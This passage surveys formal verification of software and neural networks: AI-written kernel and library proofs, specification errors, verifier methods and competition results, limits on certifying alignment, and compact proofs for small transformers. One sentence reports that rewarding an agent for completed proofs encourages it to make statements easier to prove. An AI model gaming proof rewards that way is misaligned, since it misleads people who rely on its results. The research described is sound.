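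The cost of an AI-written proof of a whole operating-system kernel is harder to estimate. At 2.3 cents per line, the 165,000 lines of seL4's main proof would cost about $3,800. But AI-written proofs can be much longer than human ones. If Claude's proof were 80 times as long, as the comparison with cJSON might suggest, it would have about 13 million lines and cost $300,000, as much as the Fermat proof. The human proof of seL4 took 11 person-years, worth between $1.5 million and $2.75 million at the same rates as before, which is at least five times the higher AI estimate.

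These figures are rough guesses that assume a model can prove a kernel fully correct. seL4 is harder to verify than most software because its parts depend so heavily on one another. The Signal proofs make the assumption more plausible than it was when Heiser expressed his doubts in 2025. The comparison would be misleading for cJSON. At the seL4 team's pace, a person would need a little over half a year to prove 391 lines of C fully correct, but Claude proved only that the program exits normally.

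The seL4 record also suggests why AI should help so much here. Most of the effort in one major part of the proof went into finding and proving invariants. No one has to check an AI model's choice of invariants, because a false one cannot be proved and a useless one will not help prove the final theorem. Writing the specifications took the team only half a person-year, but mistakes in a specification can go unnoticed. If the specification work stayed the same and the proof cost $300,000, the verification burden would fall from 5 to about 1.

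Teams would also have to pay for proof work again whenever the program changed. A theorem about compiled code applies to one exact sequence of instructions, so even recompiling with a new compiler version can invalidate the proof. Cheap proof repairs would remove one of the main reasons the seL4 team postponed improvements, but none of these projects has run long enough to show what maintenance costs.

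### What still takes human judgement

*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) lists the decisions an engineer must make before proving anything about a queue that several parts of a program use at once. The engineer must decide whether to show that the queue never corrupts memory, that items leave in the order they arrived, or that no part of the program can block the others. The engineer must also decide whether a request for memory can fail. A model can suggest answers, but the right ones depend on how people will use the queue. Tolmach and Klaus work for Runtime Verification, which sells this kind of expertise, so they have an interest in saying that it is still needed, but the evidence from other projects mostly supports them.

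AI still makes serious mistakes when modelling the system. The CPython project's model of a function that writes JSON assumed that requests for memory always succeed, so the project proved a valid theorem that was wrong about real Python. It found the error only by testing the theorem's statement against the real program. Tolmach and Klaus describe a similar failure in the SysMoBench benchmark. Researchers asked Claude to model etcd, a database that uses the Raft protocol to keep several copies of its data consistent. Claude produced essentially the model from the original Raft paper, and that model passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code.

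Smaller errors can be harder to notice. In a model of ZooKeeper, another system that coordinates servers, the AI used a set to store the votes a server receives. If a server votes for A and then changes its vote to B, the set contains both votes. The real code overwrites the first vote, so the model and the code can elect different leaders. Across the leading AI models, the specifications they wrote for the benchmark scored nearly 100% on syntax but only about 46% on agreement with the code.

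Translating the program with a fixed set of rules is safer than asking a language model to rewrite it. If a rule is wrong, correcting it fixes every program that used it. Proving theorems about compiled code avoids translation, but somebody still has to describe the processor and the operating system correctly. That description can serve many programs. Anthropic and Theorem used the same kind of machine model for all 239 entry points, much as Arm uses one description of its instruction set for many processors.

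Machine-written specifications have the same problem. Tolmach and Klaus give an example from the FaithformBench benchmark, in which an AI had to translate into Lean the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. The AI made x a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the false claim became provable. A reader who saw only that Lean had accepted the proof would have believed the answer was 51.

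Such mistakes are common. In another study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, an agent translated graduate-level mathematics into Lean. Lean accepted 89.5% of the statements, but only 60.5% of the total kept their original meaning, so about a third of the accepted statements were wrong. Rewarding an agent for completing proofs also encourages it to make the statements easier to prove. The risk of translation errors seems manageable, as Kleppmann called it, only when someone checks the translation carefully.

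One defence is to settle the statement before the proving starts. In the Fermat project, a person wrote the final statement, and a separate program confirmed that it matched the version already in Mathlib. Claude wrote the other 29,510 theorem statements, but nobody has to check what those mean to trust the result. If one of them was not what Claude intended, it either still helped prove the final theorem or was useless.

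A software theorem needs far more checking because its statement depends on many definitions. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that most of the human work in a cryptography project went into statements and definitions, which people reviewed over dozens of iterations. A full protocol can require auditing a thousand lines of Lean. Succinct still found this much easier than checking every argument in the original paper by hand.

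For Signal, the proofs rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the Arm instruction set. If a reviewer could check 100 lines an hour, these would take 260 hours, or six or seven working weeks. The proof checker makes it unnecessary to read the 6.5 million lines of proof, which would take 65,000 hours at that speed, or about 36 person-years. Using AI to review the specifications would also save time, but it can't yet reliably replace human review. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which some AI-written program specifications accepted wrong outputs, others rejected correct ones, and AI judges missed a quarter of the faults.

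## What verifiers can prove about trained networks

Claude's proofs about open-source libraries concern instructions that come from programmers, but a trained network's behaviour comes from its weights, so researchers have built separate tools to reason about it. A neural network verifier takes one trained network and a precise input-output property, and tries to prove the property or refute it with a counterexample. Verifiers have proved properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but they often fail on transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters.

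### Stating the property

Let f be the network, X a set of inputs and Y a set of acceptable outputs. The property to verify is that f(x) lies in Y for every x in X. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) explains that verifiers, like SMT solvers, search for a violation, which here is an x in X with f(x) outside Y.

Researchers study local robustness more than any other property. Suppose a classifier gives an image x₀ its correct label, c. X then contains every image whose values each differ from those of x₀ by at most ε, and Y contains every output in which c has the highest score. A 32 × 32-pixel colour image consists of 3,072 whole numbers from 0 to 255. If ε is 2, X contains up to 5³⁰⁷² images, or about 10²¹⁴⁷. One proof covers all of them but not another photograph of the same object.

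A second standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its 45 small networks each take five numbers describing the positions and speeds of two aircraft, and score five possible advisories. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks, one of which covers an intruder approaching head-on:

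- X: the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead, and flying almost directly towards the aircraft. The aircraft's speed is at least 980 feet per second and the intruder's is at least 960.
- Y: "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score.

This rules out one clearly wrong advisory. A network that advised turning into the intruder's path would still satisfy it.

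### Bounding a tiny network

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and the output

relu(x₁ − x₂) + relu(x₂ − x₁),

where relu replaces negative numbers with 0. At least one of the two terms is always 0, so the output is just the distance between x₁ and x₂, and its maximum is 1.

Passing intervals through the network bounds the output with the least computation. Since x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, the first term lies between 0 and 1. The second does too, so the sum is at most 2. That bound is valid but too loose to prove that the output never exceeds 1. Interval arithmetic treats the two terms as independent, so it allows both to be 1 at once, which no input can achieve.

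Splitting the problem into two cases gives the exact answer. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the second term is 0 and the first is at most 1. If x₁ < x₂, the first term is 0 and the second is at most 1. Every input falls into one of these cases, so the output never exceeds 1.

Interval bounds get much looser as networks get deeper. Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured this on handwritten-digit classifiers by replacing the tighter bounds on some intermediate neurons with interval bounds. This moved the final bounds by up to about 6 in a four-layer network and by almost 800 in a six-layer one.

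Linear relaxation gives tighter bounds because it keeps track of how each neuron depends on the inputs. Suppose a neuron's input z can be anywhere from l to u, where l is negative and u is positive. Then

λz ≤ relu(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any λ between 0 and 1. The upper bound is the straight line joining the two ends of the relu curve. In the tiny network, l = −1 and u = 1, so the line is (z + 1)/2. The two terms are therefore at most (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 and (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2. When the verifier adds these, x₁ and x₂ cancel and the total is exactly 1, so it does not need to split.

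Linear relaxation isn't always exact. If the second term is relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1) instead, the true maximum is still 1 and intervals still give 2, but the relaxed terms add up to x₁ + 1/2, which can be as large as 1.5.

### Branch and bound

Verifiers combine relaxation with splitting in a method called branch and bound. They first compute a bound for the whole input set. If it is too loose, they split on the sign of one neuron's input and bound each case separately, repeating this wherever the bound is still too loose.

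For the modified network, the first bound is 1.5, so the verifier splits on the sign of x₁ − x₂. If this difference is negative, the first term is 0 and the second is at most 1, which finishes that case. If not, relaxation still gives 1.5, so the verifier splits again on the sign of x₁ + x₂ − 1. The output is x₁ − x₂ when that sum is negative and 2x₁ − 1 otherwise, and both are at most 1. The proof needs only three cases, although two neurons have four combinations of signs.

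A neuron is undecided if its input can be positive for some x in X and negative for others. With k undecided neurons, there can be up to 2ᵏ combinations of signs. Thirty undecided neurons give up to about a billion, and if all 300 neurons in an ACAS Xu network were undecided, there could be about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Good bounds let the verifier discard large groups of combinations. Shrinking X also helps, because fewer neurons are then undecided.

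The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, processes up to hundreds of thousands of cases together on a graphics processor. It also adjusts λ separately for each neuron to tighten the final bound, which remains valid for any λ between 0 and 1. A verifier that stops after the first bound is quick but may return "unknown". Further splitting will settle any property of a relu network, given enough time and exact arithmetic.

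### Limits from complexity theory

Katz and colleagues also proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Their proof turns 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, into a network. Solving 3-SAT means determining whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or not b or c".

One way to do the translation is to represent true as 1 and false as 0. Then relu(1 − a − (1 − b) − c) is 1 if the example clause is false and 0 if it is true. The network's first output adds up one such term per clause, so it is 0 only if every clause is true. The inputs could also be fractions, so a second output adds up relu(x) − relu(2x − 1) for each variable x. For x between 0 and 1, that expression is 0 only at 0 and 1. An input that makes both outputs 0 is therefore a solution to the puzzle. A verifier that was fast on every network would solve every such puzzle quickly.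 That would mean P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false.

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many real instances are easier. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes 100 networks built from such puzzles, with up to 100 variables. Four verifiers solved all 100.

Rice's theorem, sometimes cited as a more basic obstacle, does not rule out verifying feedforward networks. It states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial behaviour. That result depends on programs that can run forever with unlimited memory. A feedforward network does a fixed amount of arithmetic, so an algorithm could in principle check every combination of signs. The theorem also does not prevent proofs about individual programs, such as the proof of seL4.

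In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) accepts that Rice's theorem does not apply to deployed language models, because their context windows and numerical precision are finite. But a finite set of inputs can still be far too large to check one by one. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, reads up to 1,024 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, which allows about 10⁴⁸¹⁴ full-length inputs.

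Agarwal argues instead that no procedure for certifying alignment can have all three of these properties:

- Sound: it never certifies a misaligned system.
- Complete: it never rejects an aligned one.
- Fast: its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the system.

A verifier can have any two of soundness, completeness and speed. Branch and bound can be sound and complete but may take exponential time. A single pass of linear relaxation is sound and fast but leaves some true properties unproved. A procedure that certifies every property is complete and fast but useless, because it also certifies false ones.

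Agarwal gives two arguments for the three-way limit, one based on NP-completeness and the other on the limited number of inputs a fast procedure can try. Suppose a model outputs 1 when x > θ and 0 otherwise, and counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. The models with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 behave identically unless x is between those values, so a tester who never tries such an x cannot tell them apart. Any n queries between 0 and 1 leave an untested gap of at least 1/(n + 1) in which two such models could differ.

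The second argument applies to testers who see only outputs, as most outside evaluators of commercial models do. It does not apply to a verifier that reads the weights, because θ is one of the weights. Agarwal says this barrier would remain even if P = NP, but in that case a sound, complete and fast verifier would exist for ReLU networks and properties like those of ACAS Xu. For verifiers that read the weights, the result therefore depends on NP-completeness and on P ≠ NP.

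Even then, it rules out only a procedure that works for every network. Developers choose which network to deploy, so they can reject one that is too hard to verify and train another.

### Training networks to be verifiable

Some network designs are easier to verify. Two-level lattice networks compute a maximum of minimums of linear functions, a structure that specialized algorithms can exploit. The 2026 competition included 32 of them, with up to 67 million parameters, and five general-purpose verifiers solved every one. But each network had only two inputs and was generated at random rather than trained on a task, so the result doesn't show that such networks can do useful work.

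Certified training applies more widely. It lowers the network's error on each example, as ordinary training does, but also lowers an upper bound on the error over every small change to that example. The training program calculates this bound by passing intervals through the network. This favours weights for which quickly computed bounds are tight.

Ladner and colleagues report the downside of this for six image classifiers trained by one of the competition's organisers with a recent method. The table shows four of them. "Proved" is the share of test images that the network classified correctly and at which α,β-CROWN proved it locally robust. The verifier had 1,000 seconds per image.

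| Images and largest change to each value | Network | Accuracy | Proved | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

Ordinary classifiers get over 95% of CIFAR-10 images right, so robustness to changes of 2/255, which people can barely see, reduced accuracy by at least 10 percentage points. Robustness to changes of 8/255 reduced it by almost 40 points.

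The wide network may be the more robust of the first two. If every timed-out image were robust, its proved share would be 74.6%, against 72.6% for the standard one. The extra neurons made it more accurate but harder to verify, so a developer who needs proofs might sensibly choose the less accurate network.

In theory, the loss of accuracy may be avoidable. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) reports a proof that some network can closely imitate the original and still be simple enough to verify with intervals. However, constructing that network probably takes exponential work, so the theorem offers little practical help.

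### What verifiers solved in competition

VNN-COMP has compared verifiers every year since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes its design. The organisers run every tool on cloud computers of equal cost. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, gets nothing for a timeout and loses 150 points for a wrong answer, so it rarely gains by guessing.

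In 2025, seven tools competed on 16 main benchmarks and 9 additional ones. The benchmarks covered image and malware classifiers, aircraft maintenance, database indexing, power grids and flight control. α,β-CROWN won, as it had every year since 2021, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples in the main track. It scored 1,566.9 out of 1,600, but the competition scores each tool relative to the best one on that benchmark, so the score shows only that other tools seldom did better.

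The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 24 main benchmarks. α,β-CROWN won again, solving 3,164 of 3,373 problems (94%). The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 and gave no wrong answers. Its developers built it in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

The 94% figure is inflated because almost a third of the problems involved sentence classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters. Without them, α,β-CROWN solved 91%. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that searches for a counterexample and then tries linear relaxation without splitting, solved 46%. Some benchmarks also leave out easy problems on purpose, so none of these percentages measures how often a verifier would succeed on a company's own network.

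The table gives α,β-CROWN's 2026 results on eight benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Problems | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu advisories | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
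| Traffic signs, two-valued weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | 12 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 80 | 68 | 12 | 0 |

The original verifier took days on some ACAS Xu problems and never finished others. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 within the limit of 116 seconds per problem, and α,β-CROWN needed about two seconds for many of them.

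A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG16 was the largest network in both years, but some of its properties allow only one pixel to change, which probably leaves few neurons undecided. No tool proved anything about the much smaller traffic-sign networks. Another benchmark uses ReluSplitter, a program that rewrites a network to have more undecided neurons while computing the same function. The two leading tools solved all 120 of its problems, while a newer tool, n2v, solved only 33.

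### Wrong answers and rounding

Verifiers have bugs. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers marked wrong. Agate had 955 such answers, mostly because a late bug spoiled its counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which came fourth overall, had 94, and α,β-CROWN had one.

A false proof is more dangerous than a bad counterexample and harder to detect. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a competition verifier that answers "proved" usually provides nothing to check. Users must therefore trust the whole verifier, whereas users of Lean need to trust only a small kernel. The competition's organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

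Until then, they rely on benchmarks with known answers. One uses the networks built from logic puzzles, and another contains hidden counterexamples that ordinary searches tend to miss. The vision-transformer benchmark lacks this safeguard because its designers removed nearly every image for which they could find a counterexample. A tool that answered "proved" every time would probably get full marks. A verifier called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, while no other tool reported more than 123. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, which is a reason to doubt its perfect score on this one.

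Rounding causes disagreements even between tools that work as intended. Verifiers' proofs are usually based on exact arithmetic, but computers round every result, so the order of additions can change the total. In 2025, the organisers found inputs that violated a property on one machine and satisfied it on another. They published two sets of results, one with strict checks and one that also accepted counterexamples that fell short of a violation by up to a millionth. The looser check raised the number of wrong answers from 2 to 20 for CORA and from none to 19 for NNV. Some of the proofs counted as wrong may have been correct for the network computed without rounding.

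The 2026 rules require a counterexample's input to lie strictly within X. If its output falls short of violating the property by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets full marks, but the organisers don't treat the result as evidence against another tool's proof. Two tools can therefore both get credit for contradictory results on the same problem. In a benchmark of 50 cruise-control problems, α,β-CROWN got credit for 34 proofs and Vibecheck for 17 counterexamples. That adds up to 51, so the organisers credited both a proof and a counterexample on at least one problem.

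Developers can avoid this problem by proving a safety margin. If a verifier proves that the correct label's score is always at least 0.01 above the others, and a separate analysis shows that rounding changes that difference by at most 0.001, then the label is also correct on the real machine. PyRAT, the verifier that placed third in 2026, accounts for rounding in its own calculations when it runs on an ordinary processor.

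### The gap to language models

Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, are harder to verify than plain relu networks because they use operations that straight lines fit poorly. The only nonlinear step in a relu layer is a single bend per neuron. Attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in the input, multiplies quantities that all depend on the input, then applies exponentials and a division.

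The networks in the vision-transformer benchmark had to be simplified considerably. They have two or three layers and three attention heads each, and they replace the usual normalisation step, which divides by a number calculated from the input, with one that uses fixed numbers after training. They classify only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and α,β-CROWN still left 77 of the 200 problems unsolved. Other benchmarks include larger networks with transformer layers. One set has networks with up to 68 million parameters, but its properties let only five inputs vary.

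So far, researchers have proved properties only of parts of language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) takes findings about individual attention heads in GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, and proves that they hold for all small changes to a given input. The proofs cover the first two layers of GPT-2 and the second layer of GPT-2 medium, which is almost three times as large. Linear relaxation did better than interval bounds on smaller models but worse on GPT-2.

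To interpret a language model, researchers use simpler networks as stand-ins for parts of it. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) prove a limit on how much a stand-in's output can differ from that of the part it replaces when someone swaps words for synonyms. They estimate the range of possible inputs to each layer of GPT-2 from examples, because verifiers cannot yet track the original set of sentences through the whole model. The results for separate layers therefore do not combine into a proof about GPT-2.

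GPT-2 is tiny by current standards. A model with a trillion parameters is about 8,000 times as large as GPT-2 and about 13 million times as large as the vision transformers in the competition. Duong, Le and Nguyen have begun work on ZonoGPT, a method for larger GPT models, so the record may not last long.

More hardware can reduce the memory obstacle. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested a network whose single hidden layer had 262,144 neurons. Its main weight matrix took about 4 GB, but computing bounds for 2,048 inputs at once took almost 27 GB. Dividing the work between two processors halved the memory each needed. Extra processors help much less with the number of cases a verifier must check, because each additional undecided neuron can double that number.

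A better verifier might also find that the desired property is false. Ladner and Althoff report that replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's prediction of the next word in 21% of their tests, so no proof of robustness to synonyms exists for those sentences.

The sentence classifiers in the competition show both problems. They are meant to recognise when someone asks a chatbot whether it is human, or asks for medical advice. A separate language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The property to be verified is that the classifier gives the right answer for every point in the smallest box that contains the sentence and a collection of rewordings. α,β-CROWN refuted 61% of these properties. Some of the counterexamples may not match any real sentence, because the box includes every point between the rewordings. Where the property holds, the proof covers the small classifier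 but not the language model that produced the numbers, and a new rewording could fall outside the box.

Verifying larger transformers may require using knowledge of how a particular network works, as recent compact proofs do for small transformers.

### Networks inside control loops

A controller's output affects its next input, so a proof about single outputs is not enough. Suppose a car is s metres from the centre of its lane, with s negative to the left, and a network f steers it so that its next position is s + f(s). If a verifier proves that s + f(s) lies between −1 and 1 for every s between −1 and 1, a car that starts within a metre of the centre will always stay within a metre of it. The range is an invariant, like those in the seL4 proof, and the verifier only has to solve one ordinary problem with X and Y to prove it.

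The proof depends on the world model, here the rule for the car's next position. If wind can push the car by up to 0.1 metres per step, the verifier must prove that s + f(s) lies between −0.9 and 0.9. A stronger gust could still push the car more than a metre from the centre.

For most machines, a safe range isn't a simple interval, so researchers train a second network to describe it. A verifier then checks that every state inside the range is safe and that the controller never takes the system out of the range. The competition's safety-certificate benchmark applies this check to control tasks in which two to six numbers describe the state. α,β-CROWN proved six of the 12 certificates and refuted the other six. The benchmark deliberately includes certificates from before and after a final round of training, so some failures were to be expected.

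For the drone controller, the aim was to prove that the drone settles into a steady position. Researchers train a function V that works like a measure of energy, and the verifier checks that V falls at every step within a given region. α,β-CROWN proved this in 68 of 80 regions and refuted it in the other 12. But the benchmark replaces the drone's equations of motion with a small neural network trained to approximate them, so applying the result to a real drone would also require a bound on that network's error.

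Cameras make the world model harder to write, because nobody has a formula for every image of a runway. In one benchmark, an aircraft steers from camera images as it taxis. The benchmark uses a second network, trained to generate the image from the aircraft's position and heading and two numbers for variations in the surroundings. This generator is joined to the controller, so the combined network has only four inputs, and nine verifiers solved all 60 problems. The proofs cover only images that the generator can produce, so they would not apply to a wet runway at dusk if it never generates one.

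### Probabilistic guarantees

When a network is too large for a proof, developers can settle for a limit on how often it fails, as NNV's developers do with a method called conformal prediction. Suppose they draw 999 inputs at random and measure the network's error on each. If a new input comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 1,000 errors. The chance that it exceeds the tenth-largest of the original errors is therefore at most 10 in 1,000, or 1%.

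The developers only have to run the network, so the computation required doesn't depend on how many neurons are undecided. That makes the method practical even for the largest language models, and *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) pursues guarantees of this kind. Like any estimate from testing, the 1% figure applies only while new inputs come from the same source as the original 999. It is also an average over possible sets of 999 inputs, so an unlucky set can give a limit that new inputs exceed more than 1% of the time.

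A network with a low failure rate on random inputs can still have bad inputs. SobolBox, one of the competition's tools, samples inputs, searches around the most promising ones, and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer calls these answers high-confidence but unsound. In 2025, it gave 55 wrong answers under the strict check and 437 under the looser one, far more than any other tool.

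## Experiments in proving how well small transformers perform

A neural network verifier calculates with a network's weights but doesn't use what the network has learned to do with them. The proof about insertion sort was short because it followed the programmer's reasons for each step. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* whether a proof about a trained network can also be short if researchers first work out how the network computes its answers, a kind of reverse engineering called mechanistic interpretability.

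The property to prove was accuracy, meaning that the network answers correctly on at least a stated fraction of all possible inputs, whereas local robustness concerns only inputs close to one example.

### Checking every input

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random start, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. For the input 7, 31, 50, 20, the right answer is 50. Each number is one token. Each transformer has one layer with a single attention head and a width of 32, meaning it represents each token as a list of 32 numbers.

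Each proof consists of a mathematical argument that a certain calculation on the weights of any such model gives a lower bound on the model's accuracy, and a record of that calculation for one particular model. The record makes up almost all of the proof's length, so the researchers measured length by counting arithmetic operations. They ran the calculations as ordinary numerical code rather than in a proof assistant, so that code is part of the trusted base.

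The simplest proof is to run the model on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 inputs and count the right answers. This gives the exact accuracy, 99.92% on average, and takes about 140 trillion operations. But each extra position in the input multiplies the number of inputs by 64. For a model that finds the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, which Gross and colleagues estimate is 2⁷⁰ times as many as it took to train GPT-3, a large language model from 2020.

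With a realistic vocabulary, checking every input is impractical even for short inputs. GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows 6.4 × 10¹⁸ four-token inputs, and checking a billion per second would take about 200 years.

### Using the mechanism to shorten the proof

An attention head gives each input token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. In these models, a number's weight depends almost entirely on its size. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4, so for 7, 31, 50, 20, nearly all the weight goes to 50. The input 49, 49, 50, 49 is harder, but 50 still gets 3.4/(3.4 + 3), or about 53%. The head then copies the numbers to the output in proportion to their weights, and the model picks the one with the highest score. The order of the numbers hardly matters. When the researchers deleted the part of the attention calculation that depends on position, average accuracy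 went from 99.92% to 99.93%.

This structure makes most of the brute-force checks unnecessary. Take a fixed last number and one particular wrong answer. Ignoring position, each number x in the input contributes a separate amount G(x) towards that wrong answer, and the model avoids it if the contributions add up to less than zero. Suppose the model is right on 7, 7, 50, 20 and on 31, 31, 50, 20. Then

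2G(7) + G(50) + G(20) < 0 and 2G(31) + G(50) + G(20) < 0.

Averaging the two gives G(7) + G(31) + G(50) + G(20) < 0, so we know without running the model on 7, 31, 50, 20 that it also avoids the wrong answer there.

The proof therefore needs to consider only inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. There are fewer than 64³ = 262,144 such combinations, however long the input is. For each one, the proof assumes whichever order is worst for the model. This "cubic" proof takes about 34 million operations, four million times fewer than brute force, and establishes an average accuracy of at least 95.3%. For models that find the largest of 20 numbers, it proves an average accuracy of at least 88.4% in under two minutes.

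Another 100 strategies avoid listing combinations of three numbers by looking at two at a time and assuming the worst about the third, which can make the resulting bound much weaker than necessary. Suppose one part of a score adds y and another subtracts it, where y is between 0 and 63. The total is always 0, but bounding each part separately gives lower bounds of 0 and −63, which only guarantee a total of at least −63. The researchers reduce this problem by first moving the second part's average dependence on y into the first part, where it cancels the first part's dependence on y.

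The table shows average results for the four-number models. In the compute formulas, v is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, k is the length of the input, and d is the width.

| Proof | Growth in cost | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | vᵏ⁺¹kd | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Cubic | v³k² | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | v²k² + v²d | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, with simplified attention | v²k² + vd² + v²d | 4 million | 67.5% |
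| Sub-cubic, without the averaging step | v²k² + v²d | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic, with the cheapest attention bound | v²k² + vd + v²d | 2 million | 31.6% |

Understanding a model's mechanism makes the proof much shorter, but each further reduction in length loosens the bound. The bound also depends on how accurately that understanding describes the model. Some proofs assume that attention follows a single pattern, and among proofs of the same length, the bound was tighter for models that fit this assumption more closely.

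Even the cubic result gives only modest assurance. The model could still fail on up to 4.7% of inputs, or almost 790,000 of them, which is about 60 times the real failure rate. Testing 60 random inputs without a failure would give a similar limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence. The proof's limit is certain, but it doesn't identify which inputs fail, so it offers little protection against someone who searches for them.

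### Why small errors loosen the bound

The attention pattern in these models is very simple. In a table of how strongly each possible last number attends to every other number, one component is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest. Replacing the table with that component alone causes only a small error.

However, calculating the whole table takes a lot of computation. A proof that needs less would simplify the smaller matrices that multiply together to produce the table. The error in each matrix is also small, but unless the proof multiplies the matrices out, it has to assume that the errors combine in the worst possible way. Gross and colleagues found that the resulting limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the accuracy bound useless.

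Simple arithmetic shows why this happens. Suppose a calculation adds 10,000 errors, each either 0.01 or −0.01. If the signs are random, most of the errors cancel and the total is typically about 1 in size. If the signs are all the same, it is 100. When a model's right answer leads by 20 points, random errors would almost certainly not change the result, but a proof that cannot rule out a total of 100 cannot guarantee that the answer is right.

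Extra layers make matters worse. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) gives a general rule for the error after each layer:

error after this layer ≤ K × (error after the previous layer) + new error,

where K is the most that the layer can magnify a difference in its input. If K is 3 and each layer adds an error of 0.01, the limit after 12 layers is over 2,600. The real error may be tiny, since few inputs would be magnified by the maximum amount in every layer.

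Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors do not build up. If they are right, better interpretability will not solve the problem, because there would be no further mechanism to discover.

### Proofs for other small networks

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, applied the method to networks that combine rearrangements of five objects. The network receives two rearrangements and must name the single one that has the same effect as doing both in turn. Five objects can be rearranged in 120 ways, so there are 14,400 possible inputs.

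The proof first constructs an idealised network that follows the researchers' explanation exactly. Because of the symmetry in that explanation, one run is enough to check the idealised network on every input. The proof then bounds how far the real network's scores can be from the idealised network's. If the right answer leads by 5 in the idealised network and the differences can reduce that lead by at most 3, the real network is also right.

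This took 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. In theory the saving grows in proportion to the number of rearrangements, so it should be larger for bigger problems. Of 100 trained networks, 45 received a bound of at least 95%, while about half received a bound of zero. The researchers inspected the failures and found that many of those networks did not work the way they had supposed. An earlier published explanation produced a bound of zero for every network.

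The original experiment used only attention, without plain layers of neurons. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied these layers in transformers that add numbers on a 59-hour clock, where 40 + 30 = 11. They found that the 512 neurons work like the thin rectangles used to estimate the area under a curve. Known limits on that method's error therefore apply to the network. Calculating these limits takes work proportional to the number of weights, without running all 3,481 pairs of inputs. However, the researchers set a low standard for success, counting any error limit smaller than the quantity being estimated.

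A proof can also show that a model ignores part of its input. Stambler, Nezhadi and Coudron (2025), in *Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs*, present an algorithm that searches for a proof that no text a user adds after a given passage, up to a stated length, can change the output. This is closer to a security property than average accuracy is. They tested the algorithm on a one-layer transformer, but the layer included neurons and the normalisation step that many verification studies simplify or leave out.

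People had to construct most of these proofs by hand for each kind of model. *Interactions between crosscoder features* tries to remove that step with a crosscoder, a second network trained to describe the activity in all of a model's layers as a combination of recognisable features. A fixed procedure then turns the description into a proof. This method gave meaningful bounds within individual layers of a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, but its bound for the whole model was worthless.

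This is difficult partly because several features often affect the same neuron at once. The researchers trained the crosscoder to avoid this. When they then kept only the strongest feature at each neuron, the description retained about 60% of the layer's performance, up from 10%. The explanation clearly improved, but it is still far from a proof about the stories.

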